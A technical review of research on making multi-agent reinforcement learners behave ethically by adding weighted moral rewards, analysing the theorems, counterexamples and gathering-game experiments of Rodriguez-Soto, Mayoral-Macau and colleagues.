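The argument compares only deterministic policies, but learning agents randomise whenever they explore. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify this restriction with the indifference principle, under which an agent can optimally randomise only among actions that are equally good. This covers randomising by the agent whose best response is in question, but not by the other agents.

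In a one-step game, randomising by the other agents cannot raise the ratio of an agent's expected gain to its expected ethical loss above the largest ratio for any single combination of their actions, because both expectations are averages over the same probabilities. Longer games are harder to analyse because the players can return to the same state and randomise again. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, point out that values in a Markov game depend non-linearly on policies, so arguments from one-step games don't carry over directly.

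The bound can fail in the following game. One agent runs a rescue boat and another runs its radio. In each round at the dock, the radio agent either passes on a distress call or closes the station for good, while the boat agent simultaneously chooses whether to do the next rescue free or for a fee of 1. Every rescue earns an ethical reward of 1. After a free rescue the boat returns to the dock, and after a paid one it retires. Reaching the person and returning each take one step.

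Let $q$ be the probability of a call in each round, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. A boat agent that always charges has an ethical return of $0.9q$ and an individual return of $0.9q$. One that never charges has an individual return of 0, and its ethical return $E$ satisfies $E = 0.9q + 0.81qE$, so $E = 0.9q/(1 - 0.81q)$. The weight needed to make free rescue the better choice is

$$\frac{0.9q}{E - 0.9q} = \frac{1 - 0.81q}{0.81q}.$$

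The radio agent has only two deterministic policies. If it always passes on calls, the required weight is about 0.23. If it never does, the boat agent's choice makes no difference. A weight of 0.24 is therefore enough against both policies. But if the radio agent passes on a call one time in ten, the required weight is 11.3, and at one time in a hundred it is 122. The boat agent can collect the fee after one call, but losing a future rescue matters only if another call comes. As calls become rarer, the required weight grows without limit, so no weight makes free rescue dominant when the radio agent can randomise.

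Free rescue is still best-ethically-dominant because it has at least as high an ethical return at every $q$, and at $q = 0$ all returns are zero. So Theorem 1 is true when the other agents follow deterministic policies but false for the full set of policies in the paper's definitions.

The theorem becomes true if every deviation with no ethical cost has a strictly positive individual cost, including when the other agents randomise. Near such cases, the deviation is still unprofitable, so no moral reward is needed to deter it. Everywhere else, the ethical loss stays above some positive minimum, so the ratio of individual gain to ethical loss is bounded. In the boat game, it would be enough to make the boat agent buy a licence for 0.01 before offering a paid rescue, whether or not a call came. The required weight would then peak at about 27, when $q$ is roughly 0.02. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues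 assume a strict equilibrium for their computation, but not for the theorem.

### Computing the weight one agent at a time

Even with deterministic policies, calculating every ratio is out of the question in most games. With only ten states and three actions in each, four other agents could behave in about $10^{19}$ different ways. The 2023 procedure avoids this by solving a few one-agent problems:

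1. Find each agent's target policy. Fix the other agents at arbitrary policies and compute the agent's best-ethical policy. The researchers use a lexicographic form of value iteration that ranks the ethical return first.
2. Fix the other agents at their targets and run the one-learner algorithm to find the weight this agent needs.
3. Use the largest of the agents' weights for everyone.

The choice of arbitrary policies in step 1 does not affect the result if the game has a strict best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, because each agent then has a single best-ethical policy, whatever the other agents do. Taking the largest weight in step 3 is also safe, because a target policy already has the highest possible ethical return, so a weight above what an agent needs cannot make it abandon that policy. However, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues worry that an excessive weight would lead agents to disregard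 their own tasks and would disrupt learning.

The workshop paper applies the procedure to the civility game with two learners, where garbage may block either agent's path. The left agent, whose goal is one cell further away, needs a weight of 0.49, and the right agent needs 0.7. Using the bin takes each agent one extra step. This delay reduces the left agent's return by less (1.18 compared with 1.68) because its more distant goal is discounted more heavily. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the common weight at 0.71, and two independent Q-learners both learned to put the garbage in the bin.

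The procedure finds a weight at which each target is a best response to the other targets, so the targets form a Nash equilibrium. Such a weight exists in many games without any dominance. In a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. Lin and colleagues prove that, in finite games with a fixed number of steps, every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium under some positive weights.

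The proof relies on the fact that, when the other agents' policies are fixed, the returns one agent can reach form a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners and flat faces, when plotted with one axis per objective. Every efficient point on a polytope is optimal for some set of positive weights. The donation box from which an agent could take any amount had infinitely many actions, which gave its set of returns a curved edge instead. A best-ethical equilibrium is always a Pareto-Nash equilibrium between individual and ethical return, so suitable weights exist for each agent. The agents may need different weights, but the largest works for all of them, as in step 3.

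### Condition 1 at the pond

The 2023 paper assumes Condition 1 to get from a Nash equilibrium to a dominant one. Under this condition, the best-ethically-dominant equilibrium is a dominant equilibrium at every weight where it is a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game. Theorem 2, which guarantees that the procedure's weight is sufficient, then follows in one step. Theorem 1 doesn't require Condition 1, so a game that violates the condition can still have a suitable weight that the procedure fails to find.

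Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider environments where some of the agents can fulfil the moral objective on behalf of all. Their example is a child who falls into a shallow pond and needs only one rescuer. In the workshop version, they reason that an agent is hardest to motivate when the others are already behaving ethically, so a weight that works in that situation should work in every other.

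This is right if, for example, diving in lowers an agent's reward by 1 whether or not anyone else dives, and the moral reward of 1 goes to whoever reaches the child first. If both agents dive, each has an even chance of getting there first. Ignoring discounting, a lone diver needs a weight of $1/1 = 1$, and each of two divers needs $1/0.5 = 2$. The procedure assumes that the other agent dives and returns 2, which is also enough for an agent diving alone, so Condition 1 holds.

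The order is reversed at the running example's pond, where the target is for both agents to help. With the other agent fixed at helping, the procedure finds a weight of 1, and the designer adds a small amount, say 0.01, to break the tie. Helping now yields 0.01 if the other agent also helps and −1.99 if it doesn't. Both agents helping is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both ignoring. With a partner that chooses at random, helping yields −0.99 on average. Making helping dominant requires three times the weight the procedure found.

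The person needs the same number of rescuers in both cases, but a second helper changes the ratio of cost to moral reward differently. With the child, a second diver halves the expected reward without changing the cost. In the running example, a second helper lowers the cost from 3 to 1, and the reward stays the same. Condition 1 is therefore doubtful wherever acting ethically becomes less costly or safer as more agents join in, which must be common.

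It may need checking even in the civility game. The procedure's weight of 0.7 is based on thrown garbage hitting the neighbour. If the neighbour could stay clear of the throw, the right agent could take the fastest route, worth 4.67, without a penalty. Making the right agent use the bin would then require a weight of $(4.67 - 0.59)/2.4 = 1.7$.

A designer can look for such failures by repeating step 2 with the other agents fixed at policies other than their targets. If any of these runs gives a higher weight, Condition 1 fails. If none does, that is some evidence that the condition holds, but it is proof only if the runs cover all the other agents' policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that the condition holds in the gathering game, the experiment in their 2023 paper.

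### A game with no ethically dominant policy

In some games, the ethical choice for one agent depends on what the other agents choose, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to these games. Suppose someone is trapped in a building with two heavy doors, each of which takes two agents to open. The agents choose a door at the same time, without communicating. If they choose the same door, they can open it on the next step, and each earns an ethical reward of 1. If they choose different doors, the game ends.

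With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left has an ethical return of $0.9q$, where $q$ is the probability that the other agent goes left, and going right has a return of $0.9(1 - q)$. Left is the ethical choice if $q$ is above one half, and right if it is below, so neither is ethically dominant. Raising the weight makes meeting more valuable but does not favour either door.

The game has three best-ethical equilibria: both agents go left, both go right, or each picks a door at random. Random choice qualifies because, when one agent picks at random, both doors offer the other the same ethical return. But two agents picking at random choose different doors half the time, and the person stays trapped. So even the 2022 requirement that every Nash equilibrium be best-ethical would not ensure a good outcome here.

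Step 1 can also go wrong without any warning. Suppose the designer fixes agent 2 at the left door, which makes left agent 1's target, and then fixes agent 1 at the right door, which makes right agent 2's target. The combined targets send the agents to different doors. The designer can catch this mistake by recomputing each agent's best-ethical policy with the other at its target and checking that neither target changes. A pair that passes is a best-ethical equilibrium, but not necessarily a dominant one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave a test for ethically dominant equilibria to future work, noting that testing whether a Markov game has dominant equilibria is an open problem.

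The designer could make left ethically dominant by changing the moral reward. If choosing the left door earned an ethical reward of 1, left would have an ethical return of at least 1 and right would have at most 0.9, so Theorem 1 would apply. But this change belongs to reward specification, not to embedding, and the designer would be giving a moral reward for following a convention that has no moral merit of its own.

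### Rescaling the moral rewards

Whoever specifies the moral rewards has to choose numbers, and it would be awkward if the agents' conduct depended on whether a rescue was worth 1 or 10. Theorem 3 removes part of this worry. Replace each agent's ethical reward $R_N + R_E$ with

$$(a_i R_N + c_i) + (b_i R_E + d_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are positive and $c_i$ and $d_i$ are any constants. The best-ethically-dominant equilibria stay the same. If Condition 1 holds both before and after the change, the procedure makes the same equilibria dominant in both versions.

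An ethical policy maximises $V_N$ and $V_E$ separately, so multiplying either return by a positive number, or adding the same amount for every policy, doesn't change which policies achieve the maximum. As with one learner, only the weight has to change. If helping at the pond earned 10 instead of 1, the weight needed for a Nash equilibrium would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the weight for dominance from 3 to 0.3.

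The added constants are harmless only if the agents receive them for the same length of time whatever they do. In the civility game, an ethical bonus of 1 for every step before arrival would reward an agent for delaying its arrival. The theorem also assumes that some policy can maximise both moral parts, so it does not cover cases like the blocked bin.

The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the relative sizes of rewards within one part. Suppose an agent has time either to rescue someone from the water, for an evaluative reward of 1, or to donate, for 0.7. The ethical policy is to attempt the rescue. Doubling both rewards doesn't change this, but raising only the donation's reward to 1.5 makes donating the ethical policy. The procedure would then find a weight that makes agents donate and leave the person in the water.

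## Two learners: the ethical gathering game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their procedure on two agents that gather apples with unequal success. Games about sharing resources are a natural choice, since Vishwanath and colleagues found that they were the only family of examples that had caught on in research on ethics and reinforcement learning. They also found that researchers mostly compared their methods with baselines that had no ethical component. The 2023 experiment includes such a baseline, but also a rival approach in which the agents themselves put morality first.

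### The game and its rewards

Two agents move around a 4-by-3 grid in which three cells grow apples. An agent picks an apple by stepping onto its cell. An empty apple cell has a 5% chance of growing a new apple at each step, unless an agent is standing on it. An agent survives if it finishes with at least 10 apples, but no agent is removed during the game for having too few.

The agents differ only in that one is stronger and always gets the apple when both step onto it at once. They can make up for this inequality with a donation box, which holds up to 1, 5 or 15 apples, depending on the version of the game. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, donate an apple or take one from the box.

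| Type of reward | Amount | When an agent receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | −1 | At every step while it has fewer than 10 apples |
| Individual | +1 | When it picks an apple |
| Individual | −1 | When it donates an apple |
| Normative | −1 | When it tries to take from the box while holding 10 or more |
| Evaluative | +0.7 | When it donates while holding more than 10 and the box has room |

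With exact apple counts, the game would have more than 5 million states, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave each agent a coarser view. An agent sees both agents' positions and which of the three cells have apples. It also sees whether it has 0, 1 to 9, 10, or more than 10 apples, and whether the box is empty, holds one apple, holds more, or is full. This gives $12^2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2^3 = 18{,}432$ states. The view leaves out the other agent's apples, so a donor can't tell whether its partner is short of food.

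The discount factor is 0.8, which the researchers considered far-sighted enough for a task that can take hundreds of steps. That seems doubtful, since a reward 20 steps ahead counts for only about 1% of its value.

### The ethical weights

To find each agent's target policy, the researchers kept the other agent still. They describe a policy in which an agent gathers apples from the ground or the box until it has enough, then stops taking from the box and donates any surplus immediately while the box has room. Once the box is full, the agent keeps gathering for itself.

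With the partners fixed at these targets and a five-apple box, the weaker agent needed an ethical weight of 2.6 and the stronger one 1.6, so both received 2.6. The weight was 2.2 for the one-apple box and 1.9 for the 15-apple box. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expected the weaker agent to need more, but they don't explain why the middle-sized box requires the highest weight.

A simple calculation gives a lower bound. If an agent has a surplus and there are no apples nearby, donating earns $0.7w - 1$ and standing still earns 0. Donating is better only if $w > 1/0.7 \approx 1.43$. All the computed weights are higher than this. One reason is that donating uses up a step that the agent could have spent walking to an apple. Suppose the nearest apple is $m$ moves away and the other agent leaves both the apple and the box alone. Donating first and then fetching the apple earns

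$$(0.7w - 1) + 0.8^{m},$$

and fetching the apple first earns

$$0.8^{m-1} + 0.8^{m}(0.7w - 1).$$

Both orders leave the agent in the same place with the same number of apples, so these sums decide which is better.

| Moves to the nearest apple | Weight above which donating first is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 1.80 |
| No apple in reach | 1.43 |

At the published weight of 2.6, an agent right beside an apple therefore does slightly better by picking it and then donating (1.656) than by donating immediately (1.62). The weight is too low to make immediate donation the best response in that situation. The coarse view may explain the discrepancy, because hiding the exact counts changes the problem the algorithm solves. The effect should be small in practice because apples grow slowly, so an agent would seldom delay a donation for long.

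### Training and results

The agents trained as independent Q-learners, each running its own copy of Q-learning and treating the other as part of the environment. Training lasted 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then ran 50 test simulations of 400 steps for each box size, and another 50 with agents that had learned from individual rewards alone. They measured inequality with the Gini ratio, which is 0 if both agents have the same number of apples and 1 if one agent has them all.

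| Rewards during training | Weaker agent's apples | Stronger agent's apples | Apples in box | Runs where both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual only | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| With moral rewards, one-apple box | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| With moral rewards, five-apple box | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| With moral rewards, 15-apple box | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

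The total harvest was between 41 and 44 apples in every version, so the moral rewards changed who had the apples without reducing the supply. The stronger agent ended up with 7 to 20 fewer apples. In one run with the five-apple box, it began donating at step 96, and the weaker agent took apples from the box between steps 97 and 181. In a run with the largest box, the weaker agent itself donated twice after securing its own 10 apples.

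The fall in the Gini ratio, from 0.28 with the smallest box to 0.08 with the largest, overstates the benefit of larger boxes because the ratio covers only the apples that the agents hold. Both agents ended up with fewer apples, and the missing ones were in the box, where neither agent could take them without a penalty. The one-apple box was already enough for both agents to survive, and the larger boxes mostly made the agents more equal by storing apples that nobody used.

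The survival figures are strong evidence that the moral rewards worked in this setting. But 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and the researchers don't report repeating the training, which could have produced different policies.

### Do the agents have dominant policies?

Theorem 1 requires each agent to have a best-ethically-dominant policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that the target policy is one, because an agent should gather, donate and leave the box alone as described above whatever the other agent does. They illustrate this with the payoffs in a single state, where both agents have a surplus, no apples are nearby and the box is neither empty nor full. In that state, neither agent's immediate reward depends on the other's action, but the agents also have nothing to compete for.

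The argument appears to fail in some of the other states their published rules allow. In one such state, both agents are on cell (2,3), there are apples on the neighbouring cells (1,3) and (2,2), and the third apple cell is empty. The weaker agent has exactly 10 apples, so it is no longer hungry but has nothing to spare. Its reward for the next step depends on where both agents go.

| | Stronger agent goes to (1,3) | Stronger agent goes to (2,2) |
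|---|---|---|
| **Weaker agent goes to (1,3)** | 0 | 1 |
| **Weaker agent goes to (2,2)** | 1 | 0 |

The weaker agent should go wherever the stronger one doesn't. Its best move therefore depends on the stronger agent's move, so it has no dominant policy, strict or otherwise. A higher ethical weight doesn't help, because the ethical return also depends on getting an apple. If the weaker agent gets one now, it can donate it at the next step, for an ethical return of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. If the stronger agent takes that apple first, the weaker agent needs two more moves to reach the other one, so the return is only $0.7 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.36$. (There is a small chance that a new apple grows on the third cell first.) Neither move is therefore ethically dominant, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. The first step of the procedure couldn't have revealed this, because a partner that stands still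 never competes for an apple.

The same rules cause a second problem that doesn't involve competition. Suppose an agent has 11 apples, the box has room for one more, no apples are nearby and the partner does nothing. If the agent keeps the norm, it can donate once, for an evaluative return of 0.7. If it breaks the norm, it can take the apple back and donate it again, receiving 0.7 every second step, or about 1.94 in total after discounting. As with the blocked bin in the civility game, no policy can reach both moral maxima, so none meets the 2023 definition of ethical.

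The conflict is harmless at the published values because the agents learn from the sum of the two parts. Taking the apple back reduces the reward by 1 and allows a donation worth only 0.56. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues remark that a donation reward of 2.34 would have led to the same equilibria as 0.7. With 2.34, the second donation would be worth 1.87, and the procedure would aim for an agent that keeps moving the same apple in and out of the box when it has no other to give.

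Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, assume that each agent has a best behaviour independent of the others, but concede that this is "hardly true" in larger, more realistic environments. The contested apples suggest that the assumption fails even on a grid of 12 cells.

The experiment therefore can't confirm the theorem, but it does show that the procedure can find useful weights where its assumptions don't hold. The procedure probably succeeds here because the partner mainly affects how an agent should gather apples. The immediate reward for donating is $0.7w - 1$ whenever the box has room, whatever the partner is doing. A designer who cares about donations and not about routes may be satisfied with that. But the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to donate alongside a different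 partner, which dominance would guarantee. Testing this would require training each agent with other partners, such as ones that never donate or ones that race for every apple.

### Changing the agents instead

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also tried keeping the two rewards separate and changing the learning algorithm instead. They used a lexicographic version of Q-learning and tested both rankings of the two objectives.

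When both agents ranked the ethical objective first, both always survived and the five-apple box filled up, but the stronger agent ended with about five fewer apples than it had with the weighted reward. When both ranked the individual objective first, they didn't use the box, and only the stronger one survived. The researchers attribute the lost apples to using a one-agent algorithm with several agents, which isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. But independent Q-learning is also a one-agent algorithm, so this doesn't explain why the lexicographic version did worse.

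Later evidence is more favourable to lexicographic learners. *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning* (Torquet Luna, 2024) used the same grid with a five-apple box, but attempts to gather an apple could fail. The stronger agent succeeded in 85% of its attempts and the weaker one in 20%, and a failed attempt destroyed the apple. Both groups of agents learned with proximal policy optimisation, a deep-learning method that improves a policy in small steps. One group ranked ethics first, and the other received a combined reward with an ethical weight of 10. Torquet Luna trained each group 20 times and tested every trained pair in 1,000 runs.

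| Outcome in 20,000 test runs | Ethics ranked first | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent fails to survive | 13 | 18 |
| Weaker agent fails to survive | 15 | 24 |
| Box not full at the end | 18 | 30 |

Neither group took unneeded apples from the box. The ethics-first agents did slightly better on all three measures in the table, and Torquet Luna reports statistically significant differences on several others, such as the time taken to reach 10 apples. But these tests treat all 20,000 runs as independent, when they come from only 20 trainings. In each group, about half of the failures to survive come from a single training. It seems safer to conclude that the two methods did about equally well.

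Torquet Luna sees it as an advantage that lexicographic learners don't need an ethical weight, but in the 2023 experiment, computing the weight took only about an hour for each environment, compared with 24 hours for training the agents. The lexicographic learner also needed its own numerical settings. Torquet Luna chose these after an extensive search, partly by looking for values that reproduced the weighted learners' ethical results.

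The case for changing the agents is strongest when one organisation builds all of them, as with a company's own warehouse robots. That organisation can make every agent rank ethics first, so it doesn't have to prove that ethical behaviour is dominant. This approach also works in some games where no weight is large enough. In the rescue-boat game, for example, an agent that ranked ethics first would choose free rescue whenever there was any chance of a distress call, because free rescue would then give the higher ethical return.

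An agent's designer can also build in a richer idea of fairness. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents with an ethics module that takes everyone's well-being into account. They play a harvesting game with unequal abilities, where only tall agents can see the berries in trees. In the gathering game, by contrast, a donation earns the same reward whether or not anybody needs it, though an environment designer could make the reward depend on how many apples the other agent has.

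Changing the environment makes more sense when the agents belong to other people. In the test with the reversed ranking, the algorithm and the game were the same, but the weaker agent no longer survived. A single setting in Torquet Luna's program determines which objective comes first, and an owner who wanted more apples would have a reason to change it. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that agents can't reverse the order with a combined reward, because they never receive the two parts separately. An agent that stopped donating would get less of the reward it is learning to maximise.

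The choice therefore depends mainly on who controls the agents. If the designer does, the results so far give little reason to prefer a weighted reward, and ranking ethics first avoids the problem of finding a large enough weight. If the designer doesn't, they can't enforce that ranking, and the environment is the better place to intervene. Even then, the designer can train lexicographic learners to find the target policies, as in the later version for five agents.

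## Five learners: searching for the ethical weight with deep reinforcement learning

The two-agent gathering game had 18,432 states, few enough for a table with an entry for every action in every state. With five agents on a full-sized grid, the game has more than $10^{64}$ states, too many for such a table. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues therefore replaced the 2023 procedure's exact computations with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose actions and estimate their value. Their method, approximate embedding, first trains agents that put ethics first. It then searches for the smallest ethical weight at which ordinary agents behave about as well as those agents. The method can handle far larger games than the 2023 procedure, but its guarantees are much weaker.

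### The game and what the agents see

Five agents gather apples for 500 steps, and each needs 40 apples to survive. An efficient agent succeeds in 85% of its attempts to pick an apple and an inefficient one in 15%. The donation box holds 15 apples. Two of the five agents are efficient in the "minority" version, and four are in the "majority" version.

The rewards are much the same as with two agents, except that the survival threshold is higher. An agent that donates a spare apple still loses 1 in reward and earns an ethical reward of 0.7.

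Each agent now sees only part of the game. In a partially observable Markov game, an agent receives an observation that depends on the state and the joint action, and chooses its own action from what it has observed. In a companion experiment on the same 16-by-32 grid, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues let each agent see the 9-by-9 area around it, at most 81 of the 512 cells.

Partial observability can undermine the proof that a large enough weight exists, because an agent without memory may have to randomise. Suppose such an agent walks past two identical doors, and someone needs rescuing behind the second. The agent can't tell which door it has reached, so all it can do is enter each one with some probability $p$. It reaches and enters the second door with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Let entering the second door earn an ethical reward of 1 and entering the first an individual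 reward of 1. For any weight $w$ above 1, the agent maximises $p + wp(1-p)$ by choosing

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2w}.$$

This approaches one half as the weight grows but never reaches it. An agent that could remember passing the first door would need only a weight above 1. Without that memory, the designer has to accept a nearly ethical policy. The shortfall in ethical return is $1/(4w^2)$, or 0.01 at a weight of 5, so a small tolerance is enough here.

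### Learning a reference policy

In the search, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues compare ordinary agents with a standard they call the reference policy, which is meant to be a best-ethical equilibrium. To find it, they extended a single-agent algorithm based on proximal policy optimisation, from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022).

The one-agent algorithm improves the ethical return and records the level $k_e$ that it has reached. It then improves the individual return while keeping the ethical return within a small tolerance $\delta$ of that level. With $K_0$ and $K_e$ standing for individual and ethical performance, and $\theta$ for the settings of the policy network, it looks for a saddle point of

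$$L(\theta, \lambda) = K_0(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(K_e(\theta) - k_e + \delta\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is never negative. It rises when ethical performance drops below $k_e - \delta$, which penalises further losses more heavily, and falls when performance is above that threshold. In practice the algorithm optimises both objectives at once, at different learning rates, so each update follows a weighted sum of the two. A lexicographic learner therefore also has an ethical weight, but the algorithm adjusts it during training.

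In the five-agent version, a critic network uses all the agents' observations to estimate returns during training, while each agent acts only on its own observations. The agents share their networks.

Skalse and colleagues proved that their algorithm inherits the convergence guarantees of the algorithm it extends, but the proof covers a single learner in a Markov decision process, not five agents learning together. One of their experiments shows how a poor reference policy could arise. In a simulated drive through a busy intersection, every algorithm they tested caused about as many collisions as random driving but still increased its task reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since a learner that can't improve its first objective at least improves its second. The same behaviour would be harmful in a reference policy, because an ethically poor reference lowers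 the standard for every weight. This doesn't seem to have happened in the gathering game, where all five agents survived in 100% of minority episodes and 99% of majority episodes under the reference policy.

### Halving the interval

To test a trial weight $w$, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give the agents the combined reward $R_0 + w R_e$ and train them with an ordinary multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation. They then compare the learned joint policy $\pi$ with the reference $\pi_r$. The weight passes if

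$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[V_{e,i}^{\pi} - V_{e,i}^{\pi_r}\Big]\right| < \tau,$$

where $V_{e,i}$ is agent $i$'s ethical return and the tolerance $\tau$ is 4.

The search starts with the interval from 0 to 10, on the assumption that 0 is too small and 10 is large enough. It tests the midpoint, keeps the lower half if the midpoint passes and the upper half if it fails, and stops once the interval is no wider than 0.2. The pseudocode in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, returns the upper end of the last interval as the answer. The final interval they report for each version of the game could have come from only one sequence of passes and failures.

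| Test | Minority version | Majority version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5: pass | 5: pass |
| 2 | 2.5: pass | 2.5: pass |
| 3 | 1.25: fail | 1.25: fail |
| 4 | 1.875: fail | 1.875: pass |
| 5 | 2.1875: fail | 1.5625: fail |
| 6 | 2.34375: fail | 1.71875: pass |

The resulting weights are 2.5 for the minority version and about 1.72 for the majority version. Donating changes an agent's immediate reward by $0.7w - 1$, which is 0.75 at the higher weight and 0.20 at the lower. Any weight above 1.43 makes this positive, yet a weight of 1.5625 failed in the majority version. Perhaps a gain of 0.09 was too small for the agents to learn from, or not worth the step that a donation takes. The minority version also requires more donations, with each efficient agent giving at least 25 apples per episode on average under the reference policy, compared with at least 10 in the majority version.

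Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give another reason for wanting the smallest sufficient weight, which is that providing rewards may use some of the designer's resources. They also found that at weights of 5 and above, the agents lost individual return for only a marginal ethical gain.

The reported total for the design is 420 million training steps. Six search runs at the reported average of 70 million steps each add up to that, so the total probably excludes the 80 million steps for the reference policy.

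In 2024, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues presented an earlier version of the method that needed less computation, in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They obtained the reference policy by training ordinary agents at a weight of 10. They also trained agents at a weight of 0 and calculated the weight at which the two policies would give an agent the same combined return. In their five-agent game, where survival took only 15 apples, the returns of one efficient agent were as follows.

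| Weight during training | Individual return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −164.65 | 15.33 |
| 0 | −125.33 | −0.28 |

The combined returns are equal at $w = 39.32/15.61 \approx 2.52$. The researchers then trained agents at $w = 2.6$, found nearly the same ethical returns as under the reference, and stopped. The search took three training runs of 40 million steps each.

However, this calculation compares a game where everyone donates with one where nobody does, so it doesn't measure what one agent gains by changing its policy alone. For one of the inefficient agents, the formula gives a negative weight, because that agent's individual return was higher when the others donated (−319.85) than when they didn't (−498.88). The calculation is still a reasonable way to choose the next weight to try, but a smaller weight might also have worked, since the researchers tested nothing between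 0 and 2.6.

### Why a larger weight may fail

Binary search works only if every weight below some threshold fails and every weight above it passes. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explicitly assume this. As in the 2023 procedure, a larger weight can't make any agent abandon an exact best-ethical equilibrium. But the search tests what the agents learn, and they may learn a different equilibrium.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe the possible outcomes with the Nash convex hull, the set of all joint policies that are Nash equilibria for at least one choice of weights. It extends the convex hull used for one learner, but lacks one of that hull's most useful properties, which is that all the optimal policies at a given weight have the same combined return. With several learners, one weight can have several equilibria with different returns, as at the pond with a weight of 1.5. Training at one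 weight therefore finds one point of the hull, and training again at the same weight might find a different one.

Raising the weight can even introduce a worse equilibrium. In the building with two heavy doors, each of which needs two agents to open it, two people might be trapped behind the left door and one behind the right. Each agent earns an ethical reward of 1 per person freed, and an agent that goes right loses 1. Without discounting, the combined rewards are as follows.

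| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes left** | $2w,\ 2w$ | $0,\ -1$ |
| **Agent 1 goes right** | $-1,\ 0$ | $w-1,\ w-1$ |

At any weight below 1, going left is strictly dominant and both people behind the left door get out. Above 1, both agents going right is also an equilibrium, but it frees only one person. At a weight of 5, an agent does better by going right if it puts the probability of its partner going right above 73%. Suppose a search from 0 to 10 begins at 5 and the agents settle on the right door. With a tolerance below 2, the weight fails and the search moves up to 7.5. It never tests the weights below 1, all of which would have worked.

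Chance in training can mislead the search in the same way, since each weight gets only one training run. If the agents learn badly in that run, the search may permanently discard the wrong half of the remaining interval. Training several times at each weight would reduce this risk, but it would take a lot of compute, at about 70 million steps per run.

### What the five agents learned

With the weights fixed, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents independently, each with its own networks and no shared critic. They measured how often all five agents survived.

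| Policy | Minority version | Majority version |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 100% | 99% |
| Learned with moral rewards | 100% | 98% |
| Learned without moral rewards | 10% | 66% |

The improvement in the minority version is large. The majority version is a weaker test, because everyone survived in two thirds of episodes even without moral rewards. That survival rate is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of both versions as games where inefficient agents cannot survive without help.

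The individual returns are less favourable. These are the averages over 2,000 episodes of the majority version.

| Agent | Ethical return: reference | Ethical return: learned | Individual return: reference | Individual return: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient 1 | 7.13 | 7.26 | 19.11 | 19.70 |
| Efficient 2 | 6.96 | 7.09 | 18.59 | 18.10 |
| Efficient 3 | 7.08 | 7.49 | 18.75 | 20.30 |
| Efficient 4 | 7.05 | 7.41 | 18.65 | 20.40 |
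| Inefficient | 0.83 | 0.00 | −7.93 | −18.10 |

The inefficient agent's individual return fell from −7.93 to −18.10. Since an agent loses 1 at every step while it is short of apples, it probably took much longer to reach 40 apples. The survival rate doesn't reflect this delay, because an agent that reaches 40 just before the end counts the same as one that gets there early. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents learned to gather faster than under the reference policy, which left less for the inefficient ones.

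They also write that the learned policies achieved better individual returns than the reference. That is true of the efficient agents as a group, but the five agents' combined individual return fell by 6.8 in the majority version and by 5.1 in the minority version. The agents most in need bore the loss, which matters because the method is meant to teach beneficence.

### Differences that cancel

The acceptance rule would not have detected this loss, because it does not check individual returns. Differences between the agents' ethical returns and the reference can also cancel out, because the rule adds them before taking the absolute value. For example, if one agent's ethical return is 3 above the reference and another's is 3 below, the sum is zero.

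In the final policies, positive and negative differences from the reference partly cancelled. In the majority version, the four efficient agents were above the reference by 0.13, 0.13, 0.41 and 0.36, and the inefficient agent was below it by 0.83. These differences sum to only 0.20, although the inefficient agent had stopped earning any ethical return. In the minority version, the sum is −2.41, within the tolerance of 4, but the absolute differences sum to 4.03, just outside it.

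A tolerance of 4 is also generous. In the majority version, one efficient agent could stop donating, losing 7.13, and the weight would still pass if the other agents together made up 3.2 of that loss.

The sum is a reasonable measure for a designer who wants enough apples in the box. The box has limited room, so one agent's donation can take the place of another's, and the agents who need apples don't care who gave them. But the sum can't establish that every agent follows a best-ethical policy, which a best-ethical equilibrium requires. Comparing each agent with its own reference would be a stricter test and would need no extra training.

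The rule also compares averages, which can hide rare bad episodes. Training the reference with a multiplier doesn't remove this problem. Singh and colleagues tested an adjustable multiplier of this general kind in the Craftax experiments. With a limit of one kill per episode, agents trained with it averaged 1.14 kills in their worst tenth of episodes.

### One ethical equilibrium among several

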